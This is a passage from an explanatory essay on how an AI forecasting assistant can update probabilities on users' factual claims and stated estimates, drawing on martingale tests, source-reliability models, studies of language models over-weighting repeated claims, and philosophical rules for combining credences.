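Both *a* and *M* should be zero. Suppose forecasts of 20% fall by 3 points on average, and forecasts of 80% rise by 3. Then *M* is 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.1. A positive *M* means forecasts move further in the direction they already lean, which researchers call entrenchment. A negative *M* means they move back toward the middle, a sign that new information is displacing what the forecaster already knew.

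*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used *M* to study how language models reason. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Some had no special instructions, some were told to consider that they might be wrong, and some were told to argue only for what they already believed. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed at each step.

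With step-by-step reasoning, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions. A score of 0.037 means that a forecast of 80% and one of 20% move about 2 points further apart with each step of reasoning, which can add up over a long chain. Instructions to be self-critical barely helped. Debate helped more, and on forecasting questions the researchers could not distinguish *M* from zero in any of the 18 combinations.

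In forecasting, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. But the models were weak forecasters by the standards of late 2026, with Brier scores close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. The study also looked only at models reasoning without new evidence, so it didn't test how they respond to information from a user.

When new evidence comes in, models may make the opposite mistake. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, see the results, and choose again. They applied the martingale and movement tests to the beliefs expressed in the models' reasoning. At every step, *M* was negative and movement was too high, even when the researchers disguised the task so that the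 models couldn't use any knowledge of chemistry. The first results moved the models' beliefs about three times as much as later ones. Choosing experiments is quite different from forecasting a merger, but each result is new information, as a user's message can be, so this warning seems the more relevant of the two.

Akke and colleagues had to correct both tests for noise, because noise makes even a perfectly rational agent seem to overreact. If an evaluator measures a prior as 5 points too high, the update that follows will look 5 points too low. If priors have a standard deviation of 20 points and independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, this alone would make *M* about −0.06. Because this noise lowers the score, it can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

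Reporting *a*, the constant in the regression, is also important. An assistant that adds 5 points whenever a user sounds hopeful, regardless of its prior, has an *M* of zero, so only the constant shows the problem.

Past updates shouldn't predict the next one either. Nordhaus (1987) tested this in *Forecasting Efficiency*, using forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so an upward revision tended to be followed by another. This would happen if forecasters took several revisions to absorb a piece of news. An assistant with a cap on the size of its updates could produce the same pattern, because it would need several messages to make the full update that the first one warranted.

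### Honest forecasts that drift

Good forecasts often drift in a predictable direction as a deadline approaches. They can still pass the martingale test, because a small chance of a large move the other way can balance the drift, as in the lawsuit example in the last section. Augenblick and Rabin have a similar example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose there are three weeks left and the chance of a gaffe is 10% each week. His chance of winning is then 0.9³, or 72.9%, and it rises to 81%, then 90%, then 100% with each week that passes without a gaffe.

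In the first week there is a 90% chance of a rise of 8.1 points and a 10% chance of a fall of 72.9 points, so the expected change is zero:

0.9 × 8.1 − 0.1 × 72.9 = 0

The objection does matter in practice for small samples, which may not include any of the rare falls. With ten independent questions like this one, the first week has a 35% chance of being quiet on all of them. Every forecast would then rise by 8.1 points, and honest forecasters would look badly biased. The movement test has the same weakness. On the quiet path, total movement is only 0.025, while uncertainty falls by 0.198. Evaluators therefore need enough questions for some surprises to occur, and the questions shouldn't all depend on the same event.

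### The forecaster who never updates

An assistant can pass the martingale test by ignoring everything it hears. If every update is zero, then *a* and *M* are zero too.

An assistant that never updates can still pass when the outcomes are included. Suppose 30 of 100 mergers close on time, and an assistant forecasts 30% for each and never changes its forecast. The final jumps from 30% to the outcomes average zero. The squared jumps average 0.21, which equals the uncertainty in a 30% forecast, so the assistant also passes the movement test.

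Suppose that users reported a certain fact in 24 of the 30 mergers that closed on time, and in only 7 of the 70 that didn't. An assistant that used these reports properly would forecast 77% when it received one (24 of 31) and about 9% when it didn't (6 of 69). It would also pass both tests, but its Brier score would be 0.109, compared with 0.21 for the assistant that never updates. Evaluators have to score accuracy too, because the tests only check whether a forecaster's updates are consistent with Bayes' rule, not whether the forecaster used the available information.

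### Did the forecast give the user enough weight?

Nordhaus calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. The errors of an efficient forecast shouldn't be predictable from anything the forecaster knew, including what the user said. When the user has given a probability, this leads to a simple regression:

outcome − final forecast = *a* + *b* × (user estimate − final forecast) + error

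If *b* is positive, outcomes tended to fall on the user's side of the final forecast, so the assistant gave the user too little weight; if *b* is negative, it gave the user too much. Suppose the assistant's final forecast is 30%, the user says 60%, and *b* is 0.2 across many such conversations (with *a* at zero). The assistant should have moved another fifth of the way to the user's 60%, to 36%. If instead its final forecast is 50% and *b* is −0.5, it should have stopped at 45%.

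*Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) examines this regression as a test of whether one forecast contains all the useful information in another. Economists had mostly used such tests for quantities like growth or inflation. The same regression works for probabilities because the Brier score is a squared error.

They also show that *b* can be positive even when the user knows nothing, if the final forecasts are miscalibrated. Suppose an assistant is overconfident, so that events it puts at 90% happen 70% of the time and events it puts at 10% happen 30% of the time. The user says 50% to everything. When the assistant says 90%, the user is 40 points lower and outcomes average 20 points lower. When it says 10%, both gaps are the same size in the other direction. So *b* is 0.5, which suggests that the assistant should have moved halfway to the user's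 forecast, when the actual problem was its overconfidence.

One solution is to give each forecast its own weight:

outcome = *a* + *b*₁ × final forecast + *b*₂ × user estimate + error

Here *b*₂ measures whether the user's number adds anything, and a *b*₁ below 1 can correct for the assistant's overconfidence. This version needs user estimates that vary. If they scatter randomly around 50%, *b*₂ is about zero, as it should be. Clements and Harvey found in simulations that the two versions agreed when each forecast was the best possible given its own information, but could disagree otherwise.

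The regression also needs a lot of data. If user estimates typically differ from final forecasts by 20 points and the assistant's Brier score is about 0.2, the evaluator needs roughly 500 resolved questions for a *b* of 0.2 to be twice its standard error. The regression can't be used for an assistant that always copies the user, because the difference between the user estimate and the final forecast is then always zero. In that case, the evaluator has to rely on accuracy and the echo baseline, which is the score an assistant would get by repeating the number it was given.

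### A test with paired prompts

All four measures can be applied to ordinary conversations, but those conversations don't show what the assistant would have forecast without the user's claim. An evaluator can get that forecast by asking the same question in two separate conversations, one with the claim and one without. Everything else should be the same, including the news the assistant can find.

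Yuan and colleagues did something similar with a number instead of a claim, adding the human crowd's current forecast to some prompts. This did not measurably improve their small models' predictions of the crowd's movement, although the number ought to be useful.

A fuller test would use four kinds of claim.

| User claim | Example | Right update |
|---|---|---|
| True and new | The regulator has approved the merger | Upward, by an amount that depends on how reliable such claims are |
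| False | The same claim, when there has been no approval | The same, unless the assistant could have found out that it was false |
| Irrelevant | One of the companies has repainted its lobby | None |
| Repeated | The approval again, in different words | None after the first time |

An evaluator can create true claims that are new to the assistant by taking questions that resolved after the model's training ended, hiding a real news article from the assistant's search tool, and having the user report the article's main fact. To create repeated claims, the evaluator can have the user report something the assistant has already found.

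If an assistant can't tell true claims from false ones, it should respond to both in the same way, and the right response depends on how common false claims are. Suppose the merger has a 75% chance of closing on time if the approval is real and a 25% chance if it isn't. If 80% of such claims in the test are true, the right forecast after hearing one is 65%. If only half are true, it is 50%. An assistant that never believes its users would score best on a test containing only false claims. Evaluators should therefore choose a realistic mix, tell the assistant what the mix is or give it some way to learn it, and score the assistant by the change in Brier score across the whole mix.

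Irrelevant and repeated claims are much easier to test, because the right update is zero, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the outcome. The main difficulty is noise. If an assistant's answers vary by 5 points (one standard deviation), two answers to an identical prompt will differ by 5.6 points on average, which could easily be mistaken for a reaction to the claim. Running each version of the prompt 20 times and comparing the averages reduces the standard error of the difference to about 1.6 points. The evaluator should check individual questions as well as the overall average, since an irrelevant claim might raise some forecasts and lower others.

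Measuring the effect of a repeated claim also requires a control conversation in which the user asks for the forecast again without repeating the claim. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, although it had received no new information. If a forecast rises by 4 points when the user repeats a claim and by 3 when the user just asks again, the repetition accounts for 1 point.

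## A factual claim from the user

Suppose the assistant has put the merger's chance of closing on time at 30%, and the user writes that the regulator's staff have recommended approval. The chance is 60% if they have and 20% if they haven't. The assistant would move to 60% if it were certain of the recommendation, but it has only the user's report, which is weaker evidence because people misremember, misunderstand and sometimes lie.

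To find the right update, the assistant needs the probability it gave to a recommendation before the user wrote. The 30% forecast fixes this at 25%, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. It also needs the likelihood ratio of the report. Suppose the user is five times as likely to report a recommendation if there is one as if there isn't. The odds of a recommendation then go from 1 to 3 up to 5 to 3, which is a probability of 62.5%, and the merger forecast becomes

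0.625 × 60% + 0.375 × 20% = 45%

So the report justifies an update of 15 points, half of what the recommendation would justify. As evidence about the merger, the recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and the report about 1.9. The calculation assumes that the report bears on the merger only through the recommendation, which might not hold if the user also knows what the lenders are planning.

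*Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows that what someone says and how reliable they are always combine into a single likelihood ratio in this way. So a partly reliable source can move a belief by only a limited amount, however decisive the content. Even if a recommendation guaranteed the merger and no merger could close without one, the same user's report could raise the odds of the merger only fivefold, from 3 to 7 (30%) to 15 to 7 (68%).

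People seem to consider a report's source when they decide how much its evidence should count. In one of Hahn and colleagues' experiments, 97 students judged how convincing arguments were, such as that a drug was safe because either one or fifty experiments had found no side effects. Having fifty experiments instead of one made more difference when the report came from the journal Science than when it came from a circular email.

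### How reliable is the user?

In the example, the claim still has a 37.5% chance of being false despite the ratio of five, because a recommendation was unlikely to begin with. A ratio of five therefore does not mean that five out of six of the user's claims are true.

One way to arrive at such a ratio is a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare with a rival. A source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin flip, and the listener doesn't know which. If the chance that the source is reliable is *r*, the likelihood ratio of a report is

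(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A claim from a user with a two-thirds chance of being reliable therefore gets a ratio of 5. The claim also changes how much the assistant should trust the user. The chance that the user is reliable falls from 67% to 50%, because a recommendation had only a 25% chance beforehand and coin-flippers report unlikely things more often than reliable people do. The user's next claim, on an unrelated matter, would get a ratio of 3.

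Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people make this second adjustment. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated a person's reliability about half a point higher after hearing them make an expected claim, and 1.1 points lower after an unexpected one. A replication confirmed the rise but not the fall. When an unreliable person, such as a drug addict, recommended a cough remedy, participants believed in the remedy less than before, which Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't allow. Their response makes sense only if the person is more likely to make a claim when it is false than when it is true. Most unreliable users are probably guessing, and an assistant shouldn't change its forecast because of a guess.

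Merdes and colleagues' simulations suggest that an assistant mostly can't work out a stranger's reliability from the conversation alone. They gave simulated listeners ten reports on one claim from the same source. Some listeners revised their trust after each report, while others kept it fixed at about two-thirds, and both groups were almost equally accurate by the end. None of them could detect a consistent liar, because without outside information a liar's reports look just as consistent as an honest person's. An assistant needs some claims it can check before it has good reason to trust one user more than another.

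Agreement between independent people is much more informative. *Testimony* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) discusses reports that are "too odd not to be true". Suppose two of the firm's employees each have a 50% chance of being reliable and otherwise pick an answer at random. If there are two equally likely answers, one employee's word makes an answer 75% likely, and agreement between both makes it 90% likely. If there are a hundred equally likely answers, such as possible dates for the regulator's decision, one employee's word makes a date only about 50% likely, but agreement makes it 99% likely, because two people guessing would almost never name the same date. These figures hold only if the employees didn't get the date from each other or from the same memo.

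*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that apparently credible outside sources swayed language models far more often than users did, so the models take some account of where a claim comes from.

### What the user wants and what the user can know

The user's hope that the merger will succeed affects how much the assistant should update on the user's claims, although the hope itself is not evidence about the merger. A hopeful person is quicker to pass on good news, including good news that is false. The table gives illustrative figures for the same claim from four users.

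| User | Reports a recommendation if there is one | Reports one if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | Merger forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed, no stake | 50% | 10% | 5 | 45% |
| Wants the merger | 80% | 40% | 2 | 36% |
| Wants it to fail | 40% | 4% | 10 | 51% |
| Has no way of knowing | 10% | 10% | 1 | 30% |

The assistant should give some weight to the report even if the user wants the merger. That bias lowers the ratio from 5 to 2, which is still above 1 because this user is more likely to report a recommendation that exists than one that doesn't. The same report is stronger evidence from a user who wants the merger to fail, because it goes against what that user wants.

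As the last row shows, even a completely honest user may have no better idea of the truth than the assistant if they have only heard office gossip. Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues treat a witness's trustworthiness and access to accurate information as separate parts of credibility. In two studies with about 100 people each, a model that separated them accounted for 87% and 70% of the variation in people's estimates of how likely a defendant was to be guilty. An assistant can ask about access without offending anyone, for example with "How did you hear about the recommendation?", and the answer can change the ratio a lot.

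A likelihood ratio for a single claim doesn't account for what the user leaves out. A user who wants the merger may accurately report the staff's recommendation but omit a lender's doubts. The assistant could then give the merger too high a probability even though everything it was told is true, so it helps to ask whether the user knows of any evidence against the merger going through.

### Claims the assistant has already counted

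If the assistant had already found the recommendation on the regulator's website, its forecast would already have been 60%, and the user's claim would add nothing. The case is harder if the assistant has found only a rumour, because the user's message might be identical whether it repeats that rumour or comes from a separate source. Suppose a trade newsletter has reported the recommendation, and the assistant has given that report a ratio of 5 and moved to 45%. The forecast should stay there if the user read the same newsletter, but a user who heard about the recommendation separately from the regulator's staff is a second source, and another ratio of 5 would raise the forecast to 56%.

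Repetition raises the same problem. If the user makes the claim three times and the assistant multiplies by 5 each time, the merger forecast goes to 45%, then 56%, then 59%. That is almost as high as if the assistant had confirmed the recommendation, even though the user has learned nothing new since the first message. The forecast should stay at 45% unless the user has done something to find out more, such as calling the lawyer again.

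Some language models give too much weight to repeated claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organisations. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models generally favoured the government agency until the researchers showed the social media table twice, under the same username. All 13 models then favoured the social media user, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. The shift was 34 points when the second copy had a different username, but only 6 points when both usernames appeared above a single copy. Repeating the text therefore affected the models much more than increasing the number of people behind it.

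Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition by nearly 80% in one small model, which kept most of its original preference for the government. The models in the study had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and had to choose an answer without reasoning first. Current assistants may well do better, but developers shouldn't assume so without testing them.

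The claim may also have come from the assistant. Suppose it wrongly stated last week that the staff had recommended approval, and the user now repeats this in a new conversation. If the assistant treats the user as an independent source, it will raise its forecast from 30% to 45% because of its own mistake. Models do make such mistakes, and *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confident false memories, more than gaps in knowledge, were the main reason models' forecasts differed from market prices.

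Within one conversation, the assistant can check who mentioned the recommendation first. Across conversations, it may have no record, and the claim may have reached the user through a colleague's memo. Asking where the user heard it will catch some of these cases, and looking for an original source will catch more.

### Checking the claim

A claim that the assistant can check is worth more than its likelihood ratio suggests, because it gives the assistant something to search for. In *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), AI forecasters predicted the outcomes of 150 prediction-market questions using search results that the researchers had saved while the questions were still open. All the models were less accurate than the market. Where the gap was large, missed public information explained nearly three times as much of it as misreading did. A user with no private information can therefore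 still be very useful by mentioning a public fact that the assistant overlooked.

A failed search is stronger evidence against a claim if the fact would normally be public. Suppose a search would find a real staff recommendation 80% of the time and would never find a false one. If the assistant finds the recommendation, the forecast rises to 60%. If it doesn't, the odds that the recommendation exists fall from 5 to 3 to 1 to 3, and the forecast goes back to 30%. But if staff recommendations are confidential and a search would find only 5% of them, finding nothing lowers the forecast by less than a point. An assistant that replies "I could find no evidence of this" and goes back to 30% in both cases is wrongly treating confidentiality as evidence that the recommendation doesn't exist.

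In the 80% case, the search has an even chance of succeeding, so the assistant is equally likely to end at 60% or 30%. The average forecast is still 45%, as Bayes' rule requires, but the expected Brier score improves from 0.2475 to 0.225.

Searching helps only when there is new evidence to find. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) followed 12 models as they revisited forecasts over time. Their scores improved by 0.071 per step when there was the most new evidence and by only 0.007 when there was the least. Improvement correlated more with the amount of new evidence a model recorded than with the number of searches it made. One search aimed at the recommendation is therefore likely to help more than ten general searches about the merger.

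### Should the assistant answer conditionally?

The assistant could say, "My forecast is 45% on what I know now, but it would be 60% if the staff have recommended approval and 20% if they haven't," rather than just "45%."

The best argument for giving a conditional answer is that the user may know whether the claim is true. The 45% includes the assistant's doubt about the user. A user who has just read the recommendation doesn't share that doubt and, if they understood it, should use the 60%. A conditional answer lets them do so without first persuading the assistant.

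Conditional figures also show where the user and the assistant disagree. A user who thinks 45% is too low may believe that the staff have certainly recommended approval, or that recommended mergers nearly always close. These beliefs call for different replies, but the assistant can't tell them apart from a disagreement over a single number. Pressure also has less effect on the conditional figures, because repeating that the staff have recommended approval is not evidence of how likely the merger is to close if they have.

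On the other hand, a user who hopes the merger succeeds can quote the 60% at a board meeting without saying that it depends on the staff recommending the merger. Some people will also assume that they could raise the chances from 20% to 60% by securing a recommendation. Mergers with a recommendation close more often partly because the staff recommend the stronger cases, so a firm that lobbied successfully for one wouldn't necessarily get the full increase.

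The conditional figures may also be poor, given how AI systems did on conditional forecasts in the test mentioned earlier. But the assistant needs the same two figures to calculate the 45%, so leaving them out of the reply would only hide any errors from the user.

Conditional answers also become unreadable when there are several uncertain claims. Five of them have 32 possible combinations.

On balance, the assistant should lead with 45%, its actual forecast, and add the conditional figures when they are far apart and the user is more likely than the assistant to know which applies. If the forecast would be 47% with a recommendation and 44% without one, the conditional figures aren't worth mentioning. When the assistant gives all three numbers, they should be consistent. If it says 60% if the claim is true, 20% if it is false, and 50% overall, it has implied that the claim is 75% likely to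 be true, and the user can reasonably ask why.

### How models' updates compare with a crowd's

All of this assumes that the assistant can turn a new fact into an update of about the right size. Yuan and colleagues built a test called EvolveCast to find out whether language models can. They mainly concluded that the models changed their forecasts too little, as mentioned in the earlier discussion of capping updates, but that conclusion is less secure than it sounds.

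Yuan and colleagues collected yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 forecasts. They treated every substantial new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened. For each comment, they searched for news from the week before and kept the article most similar to the comment, which gave them 1,613 question-and-article pairs. A model first gave a forecast as of the date of the question, without the article. It then gave another as of the article's date, with the headline in the prompt. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

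The six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Three were trained to reason step by step, and three were ordinary models from the same families. The models' stated forecasts moved in the same direction as the crowd (up, down or not at all) in 22% to 35% of pairs. The larger reasoning models did best. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time. The models were evidently better at judging the direction of an update than at producing two probabilities that reflected it.

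For size, the mean squared gap between the model's change and the crowd's was 0.023 to 0.027, a typical gap of 15 or 16 points. But a squared gap can't distinguish a model that moved too little from one that moved too far or the wrong way. Two features of the scoring also make the comparison hard to interpret:

- The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of two or three points. The crowd could, and any movement by the crowd counted, however small. A model that sensibly stayed at 6 while the crowd rose by one point got the direction wrong.
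- The researchers rescaled the crowd's probabilities but not the models' in the same way. On the new scale, a crowd that went from 50% to 90% had moved only 20 points, so a model that made exactly the same change would have seemed to overreact.

It is reasonable to use the crowd as the standard because a single outcome isn't enough to judge whether an update was sensible, and Yuan and colleagues argue that a large crowd's forecast is a better guide to what was reasonable at the time. But there are several reasons to think that the model should often change its forecast by a different amount than the crowd did.

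The crowd had more information than the model. Its members could have read dozens of articles between the two dates, while the model was given one headline. If five developments raised the crowd's forecast by 20 points, a model given only one of them should usually have raised its forecast by less. The headline might not describe any of the five, because the researchers matched articles to comments by similarity after the fact. Tao and colleagues also point out this weakness.

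The model and the crowd also started from different forecasts. If the crowd starts at 50% and the model at 90%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move the crowd by 25 points and the model by about 6. Comparing the factors by which their odds changed would avoid this problem.

A small update can be a reasonable response to doubtful news. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that someone who allows that a signal may be uninformative will react less to surprises than someone who takes it at face value. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news made some of their forecasts worse, partly because they gave too much weight to rumours and to the most recent information.

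A better test would score the updates against outcomes over many questions and use the crowd's movement as a secondary check. EvolveCast shows that these six models often failed to update in the same direction as the crowd, but not how much larger their updates should have been.

Yuan and colleagues' study is also weak evidence about the assistants people use in late 2026. Within the study, larger models and those with reasoning training did better, so the poor results may largely reflect the models' size. One of its findings has already failed to hold for stronger models. Seeing the crowd's forecast did not measurably improve the forecasts of the models in the study, but Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that giving his system the market price substantially improved its forecasts on market questions. The newer models that Akke and colleagues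 tested on chemistry and biology experiments reacted too much to new results rather than too little.

### Keeping a written record of the evidence

Murphy's system is also meant to improve how a model updates. Most AI forecasters just add each search result to the text already collected. Murphy's also has the model record its current beliefs at every step: a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. The model reads this record with the latest search result, revises it, explains the change, and chooses what to look up next. It takes up to ten steps, and the system averages the forecasts from five runs.

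Murphy tested the system on 400 past forecasting problems from ForecastBench, using the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score). Higher is better, and a constant 50% forecast gets 50. The system scored 73.3. It beat Cassi's system by a statistically significant 2.4 points on shared questions, but was not distinguishable from xAI's Grok 4.20. It scored 3.4 points higher than a simple baseline that used only market prices and base rates.

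To see whether the written record was responsible, he removed it and left the rest of the system unchanged.

| Model | Score without the record | Change when the record is added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 |

The gains for the two Gemini models came mainly from market questions, where the written record lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. It also cut the typical spread between separate runs' market forecasts from 9 points to 3. GPT-5.4 got no benefit, and Murphy doesn't know why. A written record is therefore worth trying with a given model, but it doesn't help every model.

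Another experiment tested a version that kept only the record and the newest search result. On 92 questions, it scored 2.4 points higher than the version that kept everything, though the difference could be due to chance. Tao and colleagues found that forecasters with running notes did about as well as those that reread all the evidence, while processing half as much text. These results suggest that in a long conversation, the assistant can work from a good summary without weighing every message again.

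Such a record could also help when a user repeats a claim. If it already contains "user says staff recommended approval; heard it from the firm's lawyer; not confirmed", the assistant can avoid counting a repetition as new evidence. This is only a plausible extension, because the evidence in Murphy's tests came from searches, not users.

Murphy's results raise a question about the arithmetic at the start of this section, because applying Bayes' rule explicitly worked less well than the written record. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it weren't. The system turned the two ratings into a likelihood ratio. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the written record and 63.1 for no updates. Asking the model for the ratio directly was worse still, because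 the ratios were too large and often pointed the wrong way.

Bayes' rule gives the right answer when the likelihood ratios are right, but a model that judges evidence reasonably well in words may be bad at putting a number on its strength. So the merger calculation is more useful for checking the assistant's forecast than for producing it. If the assistant says 58% after an unconfirmed report, the calculation shows that it has treated the report as almost certainly true.

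Part of the difficulty was double counting. Search results overlap, so multiplying their ratios overstates the evidence. Murphy corrected for this by raising every ratio to a power below 1, and 0.35 worked best for the most accurate version. A uniform discount is a crude correction for a user's claims, though. It would reduce the first report of the recommendation from a ratio of 5 to about 1.8, so the merger forecast would rise only to 35%. If the user then repeated the claim twice, the forecast would rise to 46%.

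## A probability from the user

Suppose the merger has moved along, the assistant now gives it a 70% chance of closing on time, and the user writes only "I think 80%," with no facts or documents to check. The 80% might come from weeks of work on the deal or from the same newspapers the assistant has read. Depending on which it is, the assistant could be right to stay at 70%, move to 75%, or go well above 80%.

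### Multiplying, averaging and staying put

If the user and the assistant have independent evidence, the assistant should multiply odds. Suppose half of all comparable mergers close on time, so that anyone who knew nothing else would start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The assistant's research took it to odds of 7 to 3, so its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The user's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which implies evidence with a ratio of 4. Together they give

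1 × 7/3 × 4 = 28/3

which is a probability of 90%. The answer is higher than either forecast because each of them found a separate reason to expect the merger to close.

The base rate matters a great deal. If only 20% of comparable mergers close on time, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and it took much stronger evidence to get either of them to where they are. The general formula is

combined odds = assistant's odds × user's odds ÷ base-rate odds

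| Shared base rate | What the two forecasts imply | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Both found strong evidence for the merger | 97% |
| 50% | Both found some evidence for it | 90% |
| 70% | Only the user's evidence changed the odds | 80% |
| 80% | Only the assistant's evidence changed the odds | 70% |
| 90% | Both found evidence against it | 51% |

In the last row, the user is more optimistic than the assistant, but the assistant should still lower its forecast, because a user who went from 90% to 80% must have learned something discouraging.

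The formula assumes that the user and the assistant started from the same base rate, that their evidence is independent given the outcome, and that the user weighed their own evidence correctly in arriving at 80%. The last assumption is often false. With a 50% base rate, if events this user puts at 80% happen only 65% of the time, the combined forecast should be 81%, not 90%.

Averaging suits a different situation, in which both have the same evidence and each misreads it a little. Suppose the press coverage supports some particular probability, and each forecast misses it by a random amount that averages zero. If the assistant's typical error is *s* and the user's is *t*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the weight on the user that minimises the expected squared error is

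(*s*² − *rst*) / (*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*)

When the user's and the assistant's errors are equally large and uncorrelated, the user's number gets a weight of one half and the combined probability is 75%. When the user's errors are twice as large as the assistant's, the weight falls to one fifth and the combined probability is 72%. But people who read the same articles tend to be misled in the same way, which correlates their errors. If the correlation is 0.5 and the user's errors are still twice as large, the user's number should get no weight.

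So the assistant should stay at 70% if the user has read only articles that it has also read, and it has already learned everything from them that the user could. Given the articles, the user would then be just as likely to say 80% whether or not the merger was going to close, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

### What philosophers recommend

Philosophers call a person's degree of belief a credence, and they disagree about how to respond to someone else's. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) set out the main positions and defend their own.

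The orthodox Bayesian position is that another person's probability is evidence like any other. The assistant estimates how likely the user would be to say 80% if the merger were going to close, and how likely if it weren't, then applies Bayes' rule. Robert Winkler in 1968 and Peter Morris in 1974 worked out versions of this for a decision-maker who consults experts. Easwaran and colleagues accept it as the correct standard but object that hardly anyone can follow it. With two yes-or-no propositions and two other people who state their credences in tenths, a person needs a view on more than 300,000 possible combinations, and nobody has a prior opinion about what a professor they have just met would say.

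This objection is weaker against an assistant than against a person, because an assistant's developer may have records of thousands of user estimates. Suppose that on past questions where the assistant said about 70%, users said about 80% in 15% of the cases where the event happened and in 10% of the cases where it didn't. A user's estimate of 80% then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the assistant should raise its forecast from 70% to about 78%. The assistant doesn't need to assume anything about independence or base rates, because the records already reflect how much users' evidence overlapped with its own. However, the developer can't easily tell from the records whether this user is more like the lawyers in them or the people who were guessing.

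According to the equal weight view, which Adam Elga defended in 2007, you should give the judgement of an epistemic peer as much weight as your own. A peer is someone with the same evidence and competence. In a standard example by David Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Neither is entitled to assume that the other made the mistake.

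Most philosophers have taken the equal weight view to mean averaging, and Easwaran and colleagues' main objections are to averaging. One is that an average can never fall outside the range of the forecasts being averaged. Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 96%. The doctor ought to become more than 97% sure, but averaging lowers her confidence to 96.5%.

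Averaging in each new opinion as it arrives also makes the result depend on the order. Someone at 30% who hears 50% and then 80% goes to 40% and then 60%. If they hear the 80% first, they go to 55% and then 52.5%. An assistant that hears from several of the user's colleagues in turn would have the same problem unless it kept a list of everyone's original numbers and averaged those. A program can do this easily, but the assistant has to know which opinions have already gone into which number.

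More fundamentally, the equal weight view is hard to apply to the merger because the user probably isn't the assistant's peer. The user may have better evidence or worse judgement, and quite possibly both.

Defenders of steadfastness, such as Thomas Kelly, hold that it can be reasonable to keep one's own view when a peer disagrees. The usual objection relies on cases of perception. If two people with equally good seats watch a horse race and name different winners, each has a reason to doubt what they saw. Steadfastness is much more plausible when the other person is clearly the worse judge.

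At the other extreme, the assistant could adopt the user's 80%. Easwaran and colleagues show that if two people share all their information and agree on a forecast, and only one of them then gathers more evidence, the other should adopt that person's new forecast. A user who has read the assistant's full reasoning and also sits in the merger meetings comes close to being the person with more evidence. But the rule fails when there is a second expert. If two people agree on 70%, then separately gather evidence and each arrives at 80%, the right forecast is about 87%.

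Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying odds, a rule they call Upco, for "updating on the credences of others". They recommend it as a shortcut that matches full Bayesian updating if the chance that a person reports a given credence is proportional to that credence when the event happens, and to one minus the credence when it doesn't. Someone who rounds to the nearest tenth would then be four times as likely to report 80% before an event that happens as before one that doesn't. Upco is also a form of the equal weight view, because it treats both parties alike, and it gives the same answer regardless of the order in which credences are combined. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on a result by Dietrich to argue further that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying odds has the effect of adding the other person's evidence to one's own.

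The main objection to multiplying is that it counts shared evidence more than once. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three friends in Southern California who are planning a Saturday at the beach. It is sunny there 80% of the time, and none of them has seen a weather forecast, so each gives an 80% chance of sun. Multiplying their odds gives 98%, although they know nothing specific about that Saturday. Dividing out the shared base rate, as in the table above, brings the answer back to 80%.

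### Shared evidence

The same division works for shared news as well as shared base rates. If the articles that both the user and the assistant have read would by themselves support a forecast of 65%, multiplying the user's odds by the assistant's and dividing by the odds for 65% gives a combined forecast of 83%. The assistant has to ask or guess how much of what it has read the user has also read.

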